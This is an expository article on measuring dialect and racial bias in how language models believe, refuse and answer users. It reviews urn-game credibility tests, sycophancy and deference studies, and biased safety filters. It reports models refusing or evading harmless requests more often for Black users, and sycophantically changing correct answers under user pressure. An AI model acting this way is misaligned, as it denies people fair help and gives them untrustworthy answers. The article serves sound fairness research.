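Arnold and colleagues treat declining as throwing away valuable information. That is true if you know, as the researchers did, that the reports were 80 percent reliable. The models didn't know this, and their most common explanation was that they had no track record for the reporter. If every reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average is 0.5 and a single report is worthless. This assumption is odd, because it makes a participant who always names the wrong color as likely as one who always names the right one, but a model could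 apply it consistently to all strangers. It can't justify applying it to Black strangers and not to white ones, so the differences between descriptions are better evidence of a fault than the overall rate of declining.

The largest racial difference in declining came from GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study, set to reason at length before answering. It declined to assess 69 of 150 reporters described as Black (46 percent) and 13 of 150 described as white (9 percent). When it did assess them, it gave Black reporters an average reliability of 0.85 and white reporters 0.81. Counting each declined session as 0.5, the overall reliability was:

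- Black reporters: 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69
- White reporters: 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78

*Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) suggests measuring the credibility deficit against the reporters' actual reliability, which is 0.8 here. By that measure, the deficit is 0.11 for Black reporters and 0.02 for white ones. In the simplest version of the game, where the final belief is 0.3 + 0.4q, the average belief after a red report is 0.58 for Black reporters and 0.61 for white ones. This small difference arises because nearly half of the Black reporters had no influence at all, while the rest had slightly more than the white reporters.

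A tester who discarded the declined sessions, as audits commonly do, would conclude that Luna favors Black reporters by four points. Averages can also hide a difference in how often Luna declines. It declined to assess a Black male professor in 27 percent of sessions and a white one in 10 percent, yet both averaged 0.77 because Luna gave the Black professor higher scores when it did assess him. For children, nothing offset the declined sessions. Arnold and colleagues report that a model discarded the report of a Black elementary-school boy in 77 percent of sessions, compared with 17 percent for a white boy and 13 percent for a reporter with no description.

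The extra trust in Black reporters could be an artifact of which sessions Luna declined to give a number in. If it declined mainly when the number would have been low, the remaining sessions would overstate its trust. Arnold and colleagues checked this by trimming the white reporters' sessions to match, first removing the highest values of q and then the lowest. Black reporters still had a higher q, by between 0.010 and 0.092.

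### Results from ten configurations

The study covered six models, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort, which makes ten configurations. Each configuration played 660 sessions, 30 for each of 22 descriptions. The urns, chips and reports were the same for all ten. The table compares the sessions with reporters described as Black or white, 150 of each. The last column is the overall reliability for Black reporters minus that for white reporters.

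| Configuration | Declined, Black (%) | Declined, white (%) | Reliability if assessed, Black | Reliability if assessed, white | Overall difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34 | 13 | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35 | 47 | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30 | 33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.017 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 73 | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
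| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15 | 13 | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39 | 29 | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, low | Refused: 66 | Refused: 41 | – | – | – |

Luna is the only model whose refusals to assess reporters clearly disadvantaged Black reporters more than white ones. Terra, the larger OpenAI model, showed the opposite pattern at low effort, though by a rough calculation chance alone would produce a gap that size about once in 30 comparisons. Terra's bigger fault is that it either ignored a stranger's report or believed it completely. Haiku ignored about three quarters of the reporters in each group. Sonnet's 10-point gap at high effort could also be due to chance. Opus assessed every reporter and trusted both groups more than their 80 percent accuracy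 justified, especially Black reporters.

A safety layer blocked 54 percent of Fable 5.1's sessions before the model wrote anything. The rate was 66 percent for sessions with a Black reporter and 41 percent for those with a white one. The person's report is lost whether the filter blocks the session or the model declines it, but a block isn't a judgment of anyone's honesty, so counting these sessions as declined would be misleading.

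More reasoning effort clearly worsened the bias in only one model, Luna, whose racial gap in declined sessions rose from 21 to 37 points. At high effort, Sonnet declined more sessions overall (23 percent, up from 8), and Opus's extra trust in Black reporters grew. Terra declined fewer sessions with more reasoning (33 percent, down from 39), and its racial gap shrank. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the bias grows with reasoning effort, but these results don't establish a general rule, though they are a reason to test each model at several settings.

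Mentioning a reporter's race made models decline more often, but so did irrelevant descriptions, such as being left-handed or tall. Luna at high effort declined to assess 67 percent of reporters described as Indigenous, but mentioned identity in only 3 percent of its explanations, compared with 65 percent for *Black*. When the OpenAI models played in Spanish, their explanations for declining never cited *negro* as an identity, but 70 percent of the explanations for *afrodescendiente* cited that term as one. The explanations are also a poor guide to the numbers the models gave. Luna gave a Black professor 0.5, explaining that it had no independent information about his honesty, while Opus gave a white participant 0.9 despite noting that it had no track record for them.

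### Playing the game in dialect

Arnold and colleagues varied only the description of the reporter. Every reporter announced the chip in the same standard English, so the results don't directly show whether models are less likely to believe people who write in AAE. No published study appears to have varied a reporter's dialect and measured how far a model believed the report.

The closest evidence comes from ratings of style and character, which don't measure belief. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, all 19 models rated AAE texts lower than their SAE counterparts for professional tone and for how educated the writer sounded, by an average of 0.77 and 0.69. The gaps were much smaller for the writer's intelligence (0.18) and self-discipline (0.15), which depend less on the form of the text, and neither gap was significant in every model.

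The urn results do suggest a guess. If models decline in response to words such as *Black*, a report written in AAE with no description of the reporter might not set off that reaction. The model would then assess the reporter, and the unflattering associations that Hofmann and colleagues found could lower q. In that case the model would distrust AAE writers rather than ignore them, as happened to Luna's reporters who were described as Black. A developer would need to know which problem a model has, because the two need different fixes.

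To find out, a tester could keep the urns and the hidden 80 percent accuracy, remove the descriptions and vary the wording of the report. The original wording won't do. *My chip came up red* is the same in AAE and SAE, and the reporters in the study added "for what it's worth" and said they weren't sure how much the chip told anyone. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a model often classified false statements as truthful if the author sounded confident, so a version that lost or gained a hedge in translation would spoil the comparison. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of AI peer review, sets a useful precedent by giving separate instructions for rewriting text in a non-native style and in a low-confidence style. The reports in the adapted game could read:

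| Version | Report |
|---|---|
| SAE | My chip is red, and I haven't seen any other chips. |
| AAE | My chip red, and I ain't seen no other chips. |
| Informal SAE | my chip's red and i haven't seen any other ones |
| Random typos | My chpi is red, and I haevn't seen any otehr chips. |

Fluent speakers should write or approve the AAE reports, because automatic conversion garbles some sentences and, according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), understates how strongly models react to real AAE. After each session, the tester should ask the model which color the reporter announced, to rule out misreading.

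Two more versions would separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of naming it, as Bui and colleagues did for German. One attributes the SAE report to "a participant who speaks African American English", and the other attributes the AAE report to the same speaker. The tester should also record answers of exactly 0.5 separately. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of declined sessions from 20 to 30 percent, the tester would need about 290 sessions in each version, spread over many wordings.

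Even a well-run game gives models little reason to doubt the speaker, because naming the color of a chip takes no skill and nobody gains by lying about it. A tenant in a rent dispute, by contrast, has a reason to shade the truth. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) used higher stakes. Twenty models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement from the defendant. Adding the statement left each model's verdict unchanged in roughly 70 to 85 percent of decisions, and it made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average. A harsher verdict doesn't mean that a model disbelieved the defendant, because a statement can contain an admission. In one case, a woman on trial for stabbing her partner says she reacted when he came at her with a bottle, which admits the stabbing as well as offering a defense. Wu varied the defendants' backgrounds but not their dialect.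 A test of dialect would need statements that, if believed, could only help the defendant, such as an alibi.

### How often a model changes its answer

In the urn game, the reporter is a third party. To measure how far a model believes the user, researchers usually test whether the user can get it to change its answer. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, researchers write matched prompts that differ only in the opinion the user expresses. In the other, the model answers first, and the user then disagrees.

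Most of this research is about sycophancy, roughly, agreeing with or flattering a user more than the facts justify. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition and covers behavior from accepting false claims to excessive praise. Stanford University (2026), for example, describes a study in which 11 models took the user's side in personal disputes more often than people did. Only changes in a model's factual answers are evidence of how far it believes a user, because a model could flatter a tenant about a quarrel with a neighbor and still doubt that the heater is broken.

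Whether a model changes its answer is a cruder measure of how far it believes a user than the probability it states. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is 90 percent sure of A when the user says B. If the model assigns the user a reliability of 0.8, its odds on A fall from 9:1 to 9:4, a probability of 69 percent, and it sticks with A. If it had been only 70 percent sure, the same remark would have lowered A to 37 percent and it would have switched. In general, a model that reasons this way switches whenever the reliability it assigns the user exceeds its own confidence. If it assigned SAE writers 0.85 and AAE writers 0.80, its answers would differ only on questions where its confidence lay between those figures. To detect an effect of dialect, a tester therefore needs to use questions the model is unsure about or measure probabilities as well as answers.

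Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, show how much a model's prior confidence affects whether it changes its answer. They asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how settled its answer was, then offered a new, wrong option. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 switched on 14 percent of the business questions it had answered the same way every time, and on 30 percent of those where its answers had varied. For Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions, the figures were 7 and 77 percent. Guo and colleagues call switching from a settled answer "pure sycophancy", but that label is doubtful because the prompt in this test only asked the model to consider another option and gave no one's opinion for it to defer to.

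### Claimed expertise

If models weigh a user's word as evidence, they should give more weight to users who know the subject. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested this on seven small models that are now several generations old. When a user wrote "I believe the right answer is" and named a wrong option, the models chose it 63.7 percent of the time on average, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing among the four options. Saying that the user was a beginner or a professor changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model.

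Studies from 2026 found that models give a lot of weight to expertise when it belongs to someone other than the user. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added a line to exam questions saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, for example, B. One version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54 percent of a set of medical questions correctly without help. Its accuracy fell by 2 points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 points when a board-certified physician did. Guo and colleagues also found that models generally switched answers more often when "a panel of senior economists" or an attending physician suggested the new option than when the user did.

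Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because both Wang's and Mammen's teams tested Mistral 7B. In Mammen's study, its accuracy fell by about 10 points when the student endorsed a wrong answer and 30 when a chief resident did. The disagreement more likely comes from who was speaking. Wang's experts were users describing themselves, and a user's *I believe* may affect a small model's answers so strongly that adding a job title makes little difference. A source's authority also doesn't always make models more likely to accept a claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), as the source became more authoritative, up to the World Health Organization, four models moved further toward clearly false claims but further away from absolute claims.

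Mammen and colleagues came closest to testing style, though none of these studies tested dialect. They wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without saying who was speaking. They recorded the model's internal activity for both and took the average difference. Subtracting that difference while the model answered new questions made it less likely to follow a physician who endorsed a wrong answer. So the model's internal response to an expert's style overlaps with its response to an expert's title, which is one way a user's writing could affect how much a model believes them.

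However, the texts differed in precision as well as style. Asked how a gene-editing tool works, the professor explains that it makes precise double-stranded breaks in DNA, while the student says it's "kinda like" find-and-replace in a Word document. The result may therefore reflect the student's vagueness as much as the informality. The experiment needs repeating with equally precise answers in SAE and AAE.

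There is even less evidence about users' identities. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that earlier studies have linked different rates of sycophancy to users' language and demographic characteristics. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no significant effect of demographics on how far two models echoed users' political views, but the group of participants was small, and echoing political views is very different from believing a report that someone's heat is off.

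### Why deference is not warranted trust

Sycophancy tests mostly use claims that the user has no special reason to know. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, chose 349 such claims and wrote 32 prompts for each, some from users who seemed to believe the claim and some from users who seemed to doubt it. Other models estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply expressed. The researchers converted the probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and fitted a line for each claim:

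log-odds in the reply = a + b × log-odds in the prompt

The Pander Score is the average b multiplied by 100. In conversation, scores among leading models in August 2026 ranged from 1 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Suppose a model would express a probability of 0.5 to a neutral user. If the user seems 90 percent sure, a model with a score of 28 moves to about 0.65, while one with a score of 1 stays at about 0.5. All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted. GLM-5.2 reached 70, and Fable 5 reached 19.

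A graded measure like this could pick up small shifts that counting changed answers would miss, and a tester could easily calculate it separately for prompts in AAE and SAE. But the result would be harder to interpret, because Botas and colleagues removed prompts that contained new evidence, which makes the ideal score zero. If a model scored 20 with SAE writers and 10 with AAE writers, it would be deferring less to the AAE writers, but since neither group had given it new evidence, the AAE writers would be getting more accurate answers.

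But when users report what they have seen, a model that resists being swayed is making a mistake. A tenant, for example, knows better than any model whether the heater works. Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could do well on their test. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) addresses a similar problem by examining whether the changes a model makes in response to disagreement fix errors or create them.

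In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that deferring to users and learning from good sources are closely related. They gave four recent models exam questions along with a claim about the answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed a user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, but far less often than one from an apparently credible source. The models followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was higher. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which counts against the idea that it was just trying to please the user.

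The models that resisted users' suggestions also resisted suggestions from other sources. On questions where half of the suggested answers were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and a trustworthy source's 27 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected a lot of good advice. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 internal weights that contributed to sycophancy and set them to zero. The models then deferred less to users but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Training a model to defer less to users could therefore make it less likely to believe a tenant, whatever the tenant's dialect.

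A test of credence should therefore include both claims that users are in a position to know and claims they are likely to get wrong. Suppose a tester collects true reports about tenants' own apartments and false claims about housing law, writes each in SAE and AAE, and tests two models. The table gives invented percentages of claims each model accepts.

| Model and dialect | True reports about the apartment (%) | False claims about the law (%) |
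|---|---|---|
| First model, SAE | 90 | 40 |
| First model, AAE | 80 | 40 |
| Second model, SAE | 90 | 40 |
| Second model, AAE | 90 | 30 |

With equal numbers of both kinds of claim, each model accepts 65 percent of what SAE writers say and 60 percent of what AAE writers say. A tester who looked only at those totals would find the same five-point bias in both models. But the first model rejects some AAE writers' reports about their own homes, while the second accepts such reports equally often from both groups and corrects more of the AAE writers' mistakes about the law. SAE writers are worse off with the second model because it leaves more of their legal mistakes uncorrected.

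## Testing whether models suspect bad intent

A user who asks how to open a grandmother's back door without a key may be a helpful relative or a burglar. The most direct way to test whether a model suspects bad intent would be to ask it how likely the user is to mean harm. Researchers have instead mostly counted how often the model refuses or evades such requests, or how often a separate safety filter flags them.

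### What counts as a refusal

A false refusal is a refusal to answer a harmless request, often because it mentions a sensitive topic or resembles a dangerous one. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) identifies XSTest as the first test suite for false refusals. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answered everything would have no false refusals.

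Many refusals are partial or evasive. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) counts partial refusals, in which the model does the task but adds moral advice, as well as outright refusals. Haq and Saldías count evasions, such as asking for more context instead of answering. A model asked about the back door might explain what a locksmith does and add that entering a home without permission is a crime. If it added the warning only for users who wrote in AAE, those users would have reason to feel suspected, but a count of outright refusals would show no difference.

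Models sometimes refuse for reasons other than suspicion. In the study by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, models also declined because they lacked context or because, as AI systems, they had no personal opinions. A tester should therefore read a sample of refusals and sort them by reason.

Many services also run a filter, a separate program that scores each message for harm and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A hate-speech filter scores what a message expresses, not what its writer plans to do, so its flags are only indirect evidence of suspected intent.

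### Counting refusals and flags

The easiest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) shows that this method misses refusals that don't contain those phrases. If a user asks how people cheat on tests, for example, the model may apologize and decline, or it may recommend studying hard instead, which is also a refusal.

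Li and colleagues searched GPT-3.5's replies for stock refusal phrases and also had GPT-4o judge whether each reply was a refusal. When simulated users introduced themselves before asking, GPT-3.5 used fewer stock phrases but refused about as often overall. Simulated teenagers got the fewest stock refusals of any age group because GPT-3.5 changed the subject instead. It refused the oldest users' requests for restricted information least often, but a keyword count alone would have made teenagers look like the most trusted group.

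A longer list of keywords can catch more evasions. Haq and Saldías read 250 sample prompts and added phrases such as "please provide" to their list. Two reviewers then checked 504 replies. Every reply the list flagged was a refusal, and it missed only two or three refusals among the 336 unflagged replies. Haq and Saldías conclude that the list catches 98.5 percent of refusals, but flagged replies made up a much larger share of their sample than of the full data. Scaling the misses up to the full data suggests that the list overlooked roughly 7 to 11 percent of refusals. The list still performs well, but another experiment would produce other evasions and need another list.

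A second language model can recognize evasions that a list would miss. Im and colleagues used Microsoft's Phi-4 as a judge, and its verdicts agreed moderately to strongly with people's. In a dialect test, the judge might react to AAE, so the tester should show it the SAE version of the request with every reply.

In matched pairs, only the pairs with different outcomes help to show whether dialect matters. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 harmless requests in both dialects. The model refuses both versions of 40 requests, only the AAE version of 30, and only the SAE version of 12. Its refusal rates are 7.0 percent for AAE and 5.2 percent for SAE. If dialect didn't matter, the refused version would be the AAE one in about half of the 42 pairs with different outcomes, and chance would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 12 less than once in 100 tests.

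A tester needs to measure both the share of harmless messages that a filter flags and the share of harmful messages that it lets through. The filter's scores are also worth recording, because a shift in score that makes no difference at one service's threshold may get a message blocked at another's.

### Hate-speech classifiers

Researchers first found this problem in classifiers that predate today's chatbots. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that widely used collections of labeled tweets associated features of AAE with toxicity. Classifiers trained on them were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets offensive as other tweets. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five collections, and all of the classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often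 in AAE tweets than in SAE ones.

The problem came partly from the people who labeled the tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it was probably in. They had apparently mistaken ordinary features of the dialect for rudeness, and the classifiers learned from their labels. In a later study by Sap and others, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

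At least one classifier still in wide use, toxic-bert, shows a similar gap. In *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), it gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.28 and 10,000 SAE tweets an average of 0.15. The tweets were not matched in meaning, and Ghimire assumed they were all harmless, so some of the gap would be legitimate if, for example, the AAE tweets contained more swearing. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) reduces this problem by comparing the emotions programs detected with human judgments. The best-performing programs wrongly detected anger and disgust more often in AAE texts, and wrongly detected joy less often.

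Newer filters also have trouble with words that change meaning within a community. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post used the slur in a reclaimed sense, to express pride or friendship. All the systems did worst on the slur reclaimed in Black communities, and nearly all agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. One filter, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs as harmful.

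The comparison puts the filters at a disadvantage because the annotators had instructions to assume that the writer belonged to the community, while the filters had only the text. WildGuard's developers also built it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Even so, a filter that flags every friendly use can't be taking context into account.

Chance and Chang also added an explanation of reclaimed use to the prompt, much as Sap's team had told annotators about dialect. The explanation brought four systems closer to the annotators' judgments but moved two further away. One of the four, Google's ShieldGemma, improved largely because it became more lenient toward all posts, including those that used the slurs as insults.

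### Filters for image generators

Image generators often rely on filters that check the user's prompt. For *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) collected 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in SAE, then had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in five dialects, for a total of 27,696 prompts. They tested three text filters: NSFW-T, an open-source classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table gives the percentage of prompts each filter flagged.

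| Filter | Harmless, SAE | Harmless, AAE | Harmful, SAE | Harmful, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 15.6 | 32.4 | 71.6 | 88.1 |
| LatentGuard | 3.8 | 8.1 | 37.3 | 52.4 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30.0 | 26.9 |

NSFW-T flagged AAE prompts about 16 percentage points more often than SAE prompts, whether or not they were harmful, as though the dialect itself were a sign of danger. OpenAI's filter almost never flagged harmless prompts in either dialect, but it caught slightly fewer of the harmful ones in AAE. The drop was larger in German, where it caught 31.9 percent of harmful prompts in the standard language and 24.1 percent in Bavarian. LatentGuard missed more harmful prompts in SAE than in AAE. Kim and colleagues describe this as flagging too many harmful AAE prompts, but the filter is supposed to block harmful prompts in both dialects.

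The filters treated dialects differently. NSFW-T flagged 43.8 percent of harmless prompts in Chicano English, but 15.7 percent in Indian English and 8.0 percent in Jamaican English. A general bias against nonstandard English would not produce that pattern.

A general tendency to flag odd-looking text would not explain the result either. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the SAE prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured by a program that represents meaning as numbers. NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts with typos about as often as harmless prompts without them.

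It remains unclear whether the filters reacted to dialect or to GPT-5.4's imitation of it, because no native speaker checked the prompts. A harmless prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in SAE, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE. The AAE version replaced "dynamic jump trick" with "a sick jump trick and stuff". The slang word *sick*, which isn't part of AAE grammar, could account for much of that rise. The researchers had another model translate the prompts back into SAE to check their meaning, but that wouldn't show whether the dialect was caricatured.

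A filter can also distort the response to a harmless request without blocking it. With PromptGuard, which adjusts the prompt inside the image generator, the picture departed noticeably from a harmless request 20 percent of the time when the request was in SAE and 44 percent when it was in AAE. As with an evasive answer, the user receives something other than what they asked for. The measure is rough, though, because it also counts changes in style and layout.

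To look for a cause, Kim and colleagues trained their own filter. When all the training examples were in SAE, the filter's false-flag rates for the dialects differed from its rate for SAE by 11.5 points on average. When 1 percent of the examples were in dialect, the gap fell to about 0.1 points. That supports the idea that such gaps come from having too little dialect in the training data, but the task was unusually easy. The harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate collection, so the filter could do well just by telling the two sources apart.

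### Stated identity and dialect cues

Haq and Saldías compared how models respond when users state their identity and when only their dialect suggests it. They took 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical", and asked two open-weight models for a one-sentence response. Each prompt had six versions. Three included a bio that described the user as a male sales executive who was Black, white or Singaporean. The other three had no bio and gave the instruction in SAE, AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

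This produced more than 24,000 responses. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B never refused, so every result about refusals comes from Google's Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how often Gemma failed to complete the task in its 2,201 responses to each version.

| Version | Evasions | Outright refusals | Total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio, Black | 630 | 7 | 28.9 |
| Bio, white | 440 | 15 | 20.7 |
| Bio, Singaporean | 408 | 6 | 18.8 |
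| No bio, AAE instruction | 116 | 3 | 5.4 |
| No bio, SAE instruction | 95 | 5 | 4.5 |
| No bio, Singlish instruction | 16 | 2 | 0.8 |

Changing *White* to *Black* in the bio raised the total by eight points. Haq and Saldías also conclude that dialect cues reduced refusals almost to zero because the model's safety training doesn't register them. For AAE, the near-zero figure is a prediction from their statistical model. The observed rate was 5.4 percent, slightly higher than the rate for SAE without a bio. The fall from 28.9 to 5.4 percent therefore comes from removing the bio, and there is no sign that AAE lowered refusals. Only Singlish had a clearly lower refusal rate than SAE. No version combined a bio with a dialect, so the study can't show how the two interact.

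Evasions made up 97.8 percent of the failures, and a conventional audit would have found only the 38 outright refusals. But most of the evasions were requests for the rest of the sentence, which is a reasonable response to a fragment. Haq and Saldías reply that a real need for more context wouldn't depend on the user's race. This is a good argument that the bio changed Gemma's behavior, but doesn't show that Gemma suspected anyone. A bio may simply make the model treat the exchange as a conversation. In one reply to the Black user, Gemma completed the sentence and added "Good luck with your sales work." That could explain why bios led to more evasions, though not why the Black user got the most. Outright refusals are a better sign of suspicion, but they were too rare to compare, and the white user got the most.

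The study also found that answers were less sanitized without a bio. A classifier estimated how negatively each answer portrayed people, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers subtracted the score of the Wikipedia text the sentence came from. Answers without a bio scored about 0.02 higher, a difference few readers would notice. Answers to the AAE instruction scored only 0.006 higher than answers to the SAE one. Haq and Saldías quote an answer about a former congressman's conviction as an example of the blunter answers AAE produced, but their list of responses attributes it to the SAE instruction.

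The most serious limitation is that one artificial sentence represents each dialect, and the AAE one is partly scrambled. Testing that sentence on thousands of tasks measures its effect precisely but can't show whether other AAE sentences would have the same effect.

Other evidence does suggest that words naming a group can set off safeguards. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about social groups in English but none in Swahili, while Google's Gemini refused none in either language. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38 percent of web sentences mentioning transgender people and 22 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91 percent of what this filter and two others flagged.

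### Refusals by persona

Other studies vary only who the user claims to be. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 short introductions from invented users, each followed by a request that the model sometimes refused. It refused requests for restricted information more often when the invented user was a woman, a teenager or Asian American. But two sets of introductions for the same racial group could get significantly different refusal rates on those requests, so the wording of the introductions may explain some of the differences between groups.

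The model refused 44 percent of conservative political requests from conservatives and 76 percent of the same requests from liberals. Even naming a favorite football team changed the refusal rate. There is little reason to think a liberal who asks for a conservative argument is dangerous, so the model seemed to be tailoring its responses to users' presumed preferences more than reacting to suspected bad intent.

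Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas. Refusals depended most on the model, then on the task, then on the persona. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87 percent of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1 percent of the time. Newer models didn't always refuse less, since Gemma 2 9B refused 13 percent of the time and the older Gemma 7B 0.2 percent. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7 percent for a Black persona, 12.3 percent for a white one and 4.3 percent for a man of unspecified race.

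However, this study's prompts asked how "a Black person", for example, would label a text, so the persona was not the user. A model may refuse because such a prompt asks it to speak for a whole group, which would also explain why the refusal rate was nearly as high for white people. Llama 3 8B refused 55 percent of the offensiveness prompts when it could answer freely, but 23 percent on average when the researchers included prompts that required only a label. A test that allows only fixed answers may therefore miss refusals that users would see.

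### What fewer refusals could mean

If a model refuses fewer requests in AAE than in SAE, it may trust AAE writers more. It's also possible that AAE doesn't trigger the extra caution that the word *Black* does. Or the model may be worse at recognizing harmful requests in AAE, which leaves people with weaker protection.

A tester can distinguish these possibilities by sending some requests that are clearly harmless, some that are ambiguous (like the one about the back door) and some that are clearly harmful. The refusal percentages in this table are invented.

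| Model's behavior | Harmless | Ambiguous | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, no identity stated | 5 | 30 | 95 |
| SAE, user says they are Black | 15 | 45 | 95 |
| AAE, if the model trusts the writer more | 3 | 20 | 95 |
| AAE, if it misses the cue | 5 | 30 | 95 |
| AAE, if it recognizes harm less well | 3 | 20 | 80 |

Haq and Saldías used only harmless tasks, on which extra trust and weaker protection look identical, so their study can't show that dialect weakens protection against harmful requests. Without a bio, Gemma's rates for AAE and SAE were similar, which best fits the explanation that it missed the dialect cue. OpenAI's image-prompt results are better evidence of weaker protection, because the filter caught less of the harmful material in AAE and Bavarian.

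Weaker protection against abuse in a dialect can hurt its speakers, because that abuse often targets other people who use the dialect. Sabadin and colleagues argue that systems both flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones because they judge harm by a message's form instead of by what it does. They tested five open systems in eleven languages and found that a language a system reads badly can appear to get the fairest treatment if researchers report only false flags. They also warn that making a filter less sensitive to a dialect reduces false flags but lets more abuse through.

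Refusal counts also miss suspicion too weak to cause a refusal. If a model puts the chance of burglary at 2 percent for the SAE request and 6 percent for the AAE one, it may answer both. A tester could ask the model for that probability separately, as the urn game did for a reporter's reliability, and then check whether the model refuses or warns more often when its estimate is higher. If it doesn't, either the stated probability is a poor measure of suspicion or something else is causing the refusals.

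## Testing the answers that users receive

A model that answers willingly can still serve some users worse than others. It may get a fact wrong, wrongly tell a sick person to stay home, or talk down to someone. Researchers look for such differences by sending a model the same request in two kinds of writing and comparing the replies. Of the four outcomes, answer quality is the closest to what users experience, but it is also the weakest evidence about credence because a reply can get worse for many reasons besides disbelief.

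### Comparing accuracy, advice and tone

Accuracy is the simplest to compare, because a tester can use questions with known answers. The tester also needs to count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in SAE and 80 in AAE, it may have made ten more mistakes in AAE or declined ten more questions, and a developer would fix those problems in different ways.

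Advice often has no agreed right answer, so the tester records whether it changes when a message is reworded in AAE, and in which direction. Models generate text partly at random, so their advice can change even when the message doesn't. Suppose a tester gives a model the same 100 messages twice and the advice differs on 6 of them. If the advice differs on 14 when the second copy is in AAE, the rewording accounts for only about 8. Those changes matter more if they are all in the same direction. If the model advises four more people to see a doctor and four others not to, it is unreliable, but it doesn't treat AAE writers worse as a group.

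Fleisig and others (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English, including AAE and the English of India, Nigeria and Scotland, and had native speakers of those varieties rate the replies. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) report in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that replies to the less prestigious varieties contained more stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension. Speakers of a dialect are the right people to judge tone because they would notice an insult. But if each group rates only replies to its own dialect, the ratings may differ because some groups are stricter, so every group should also rate a shared set of replies.

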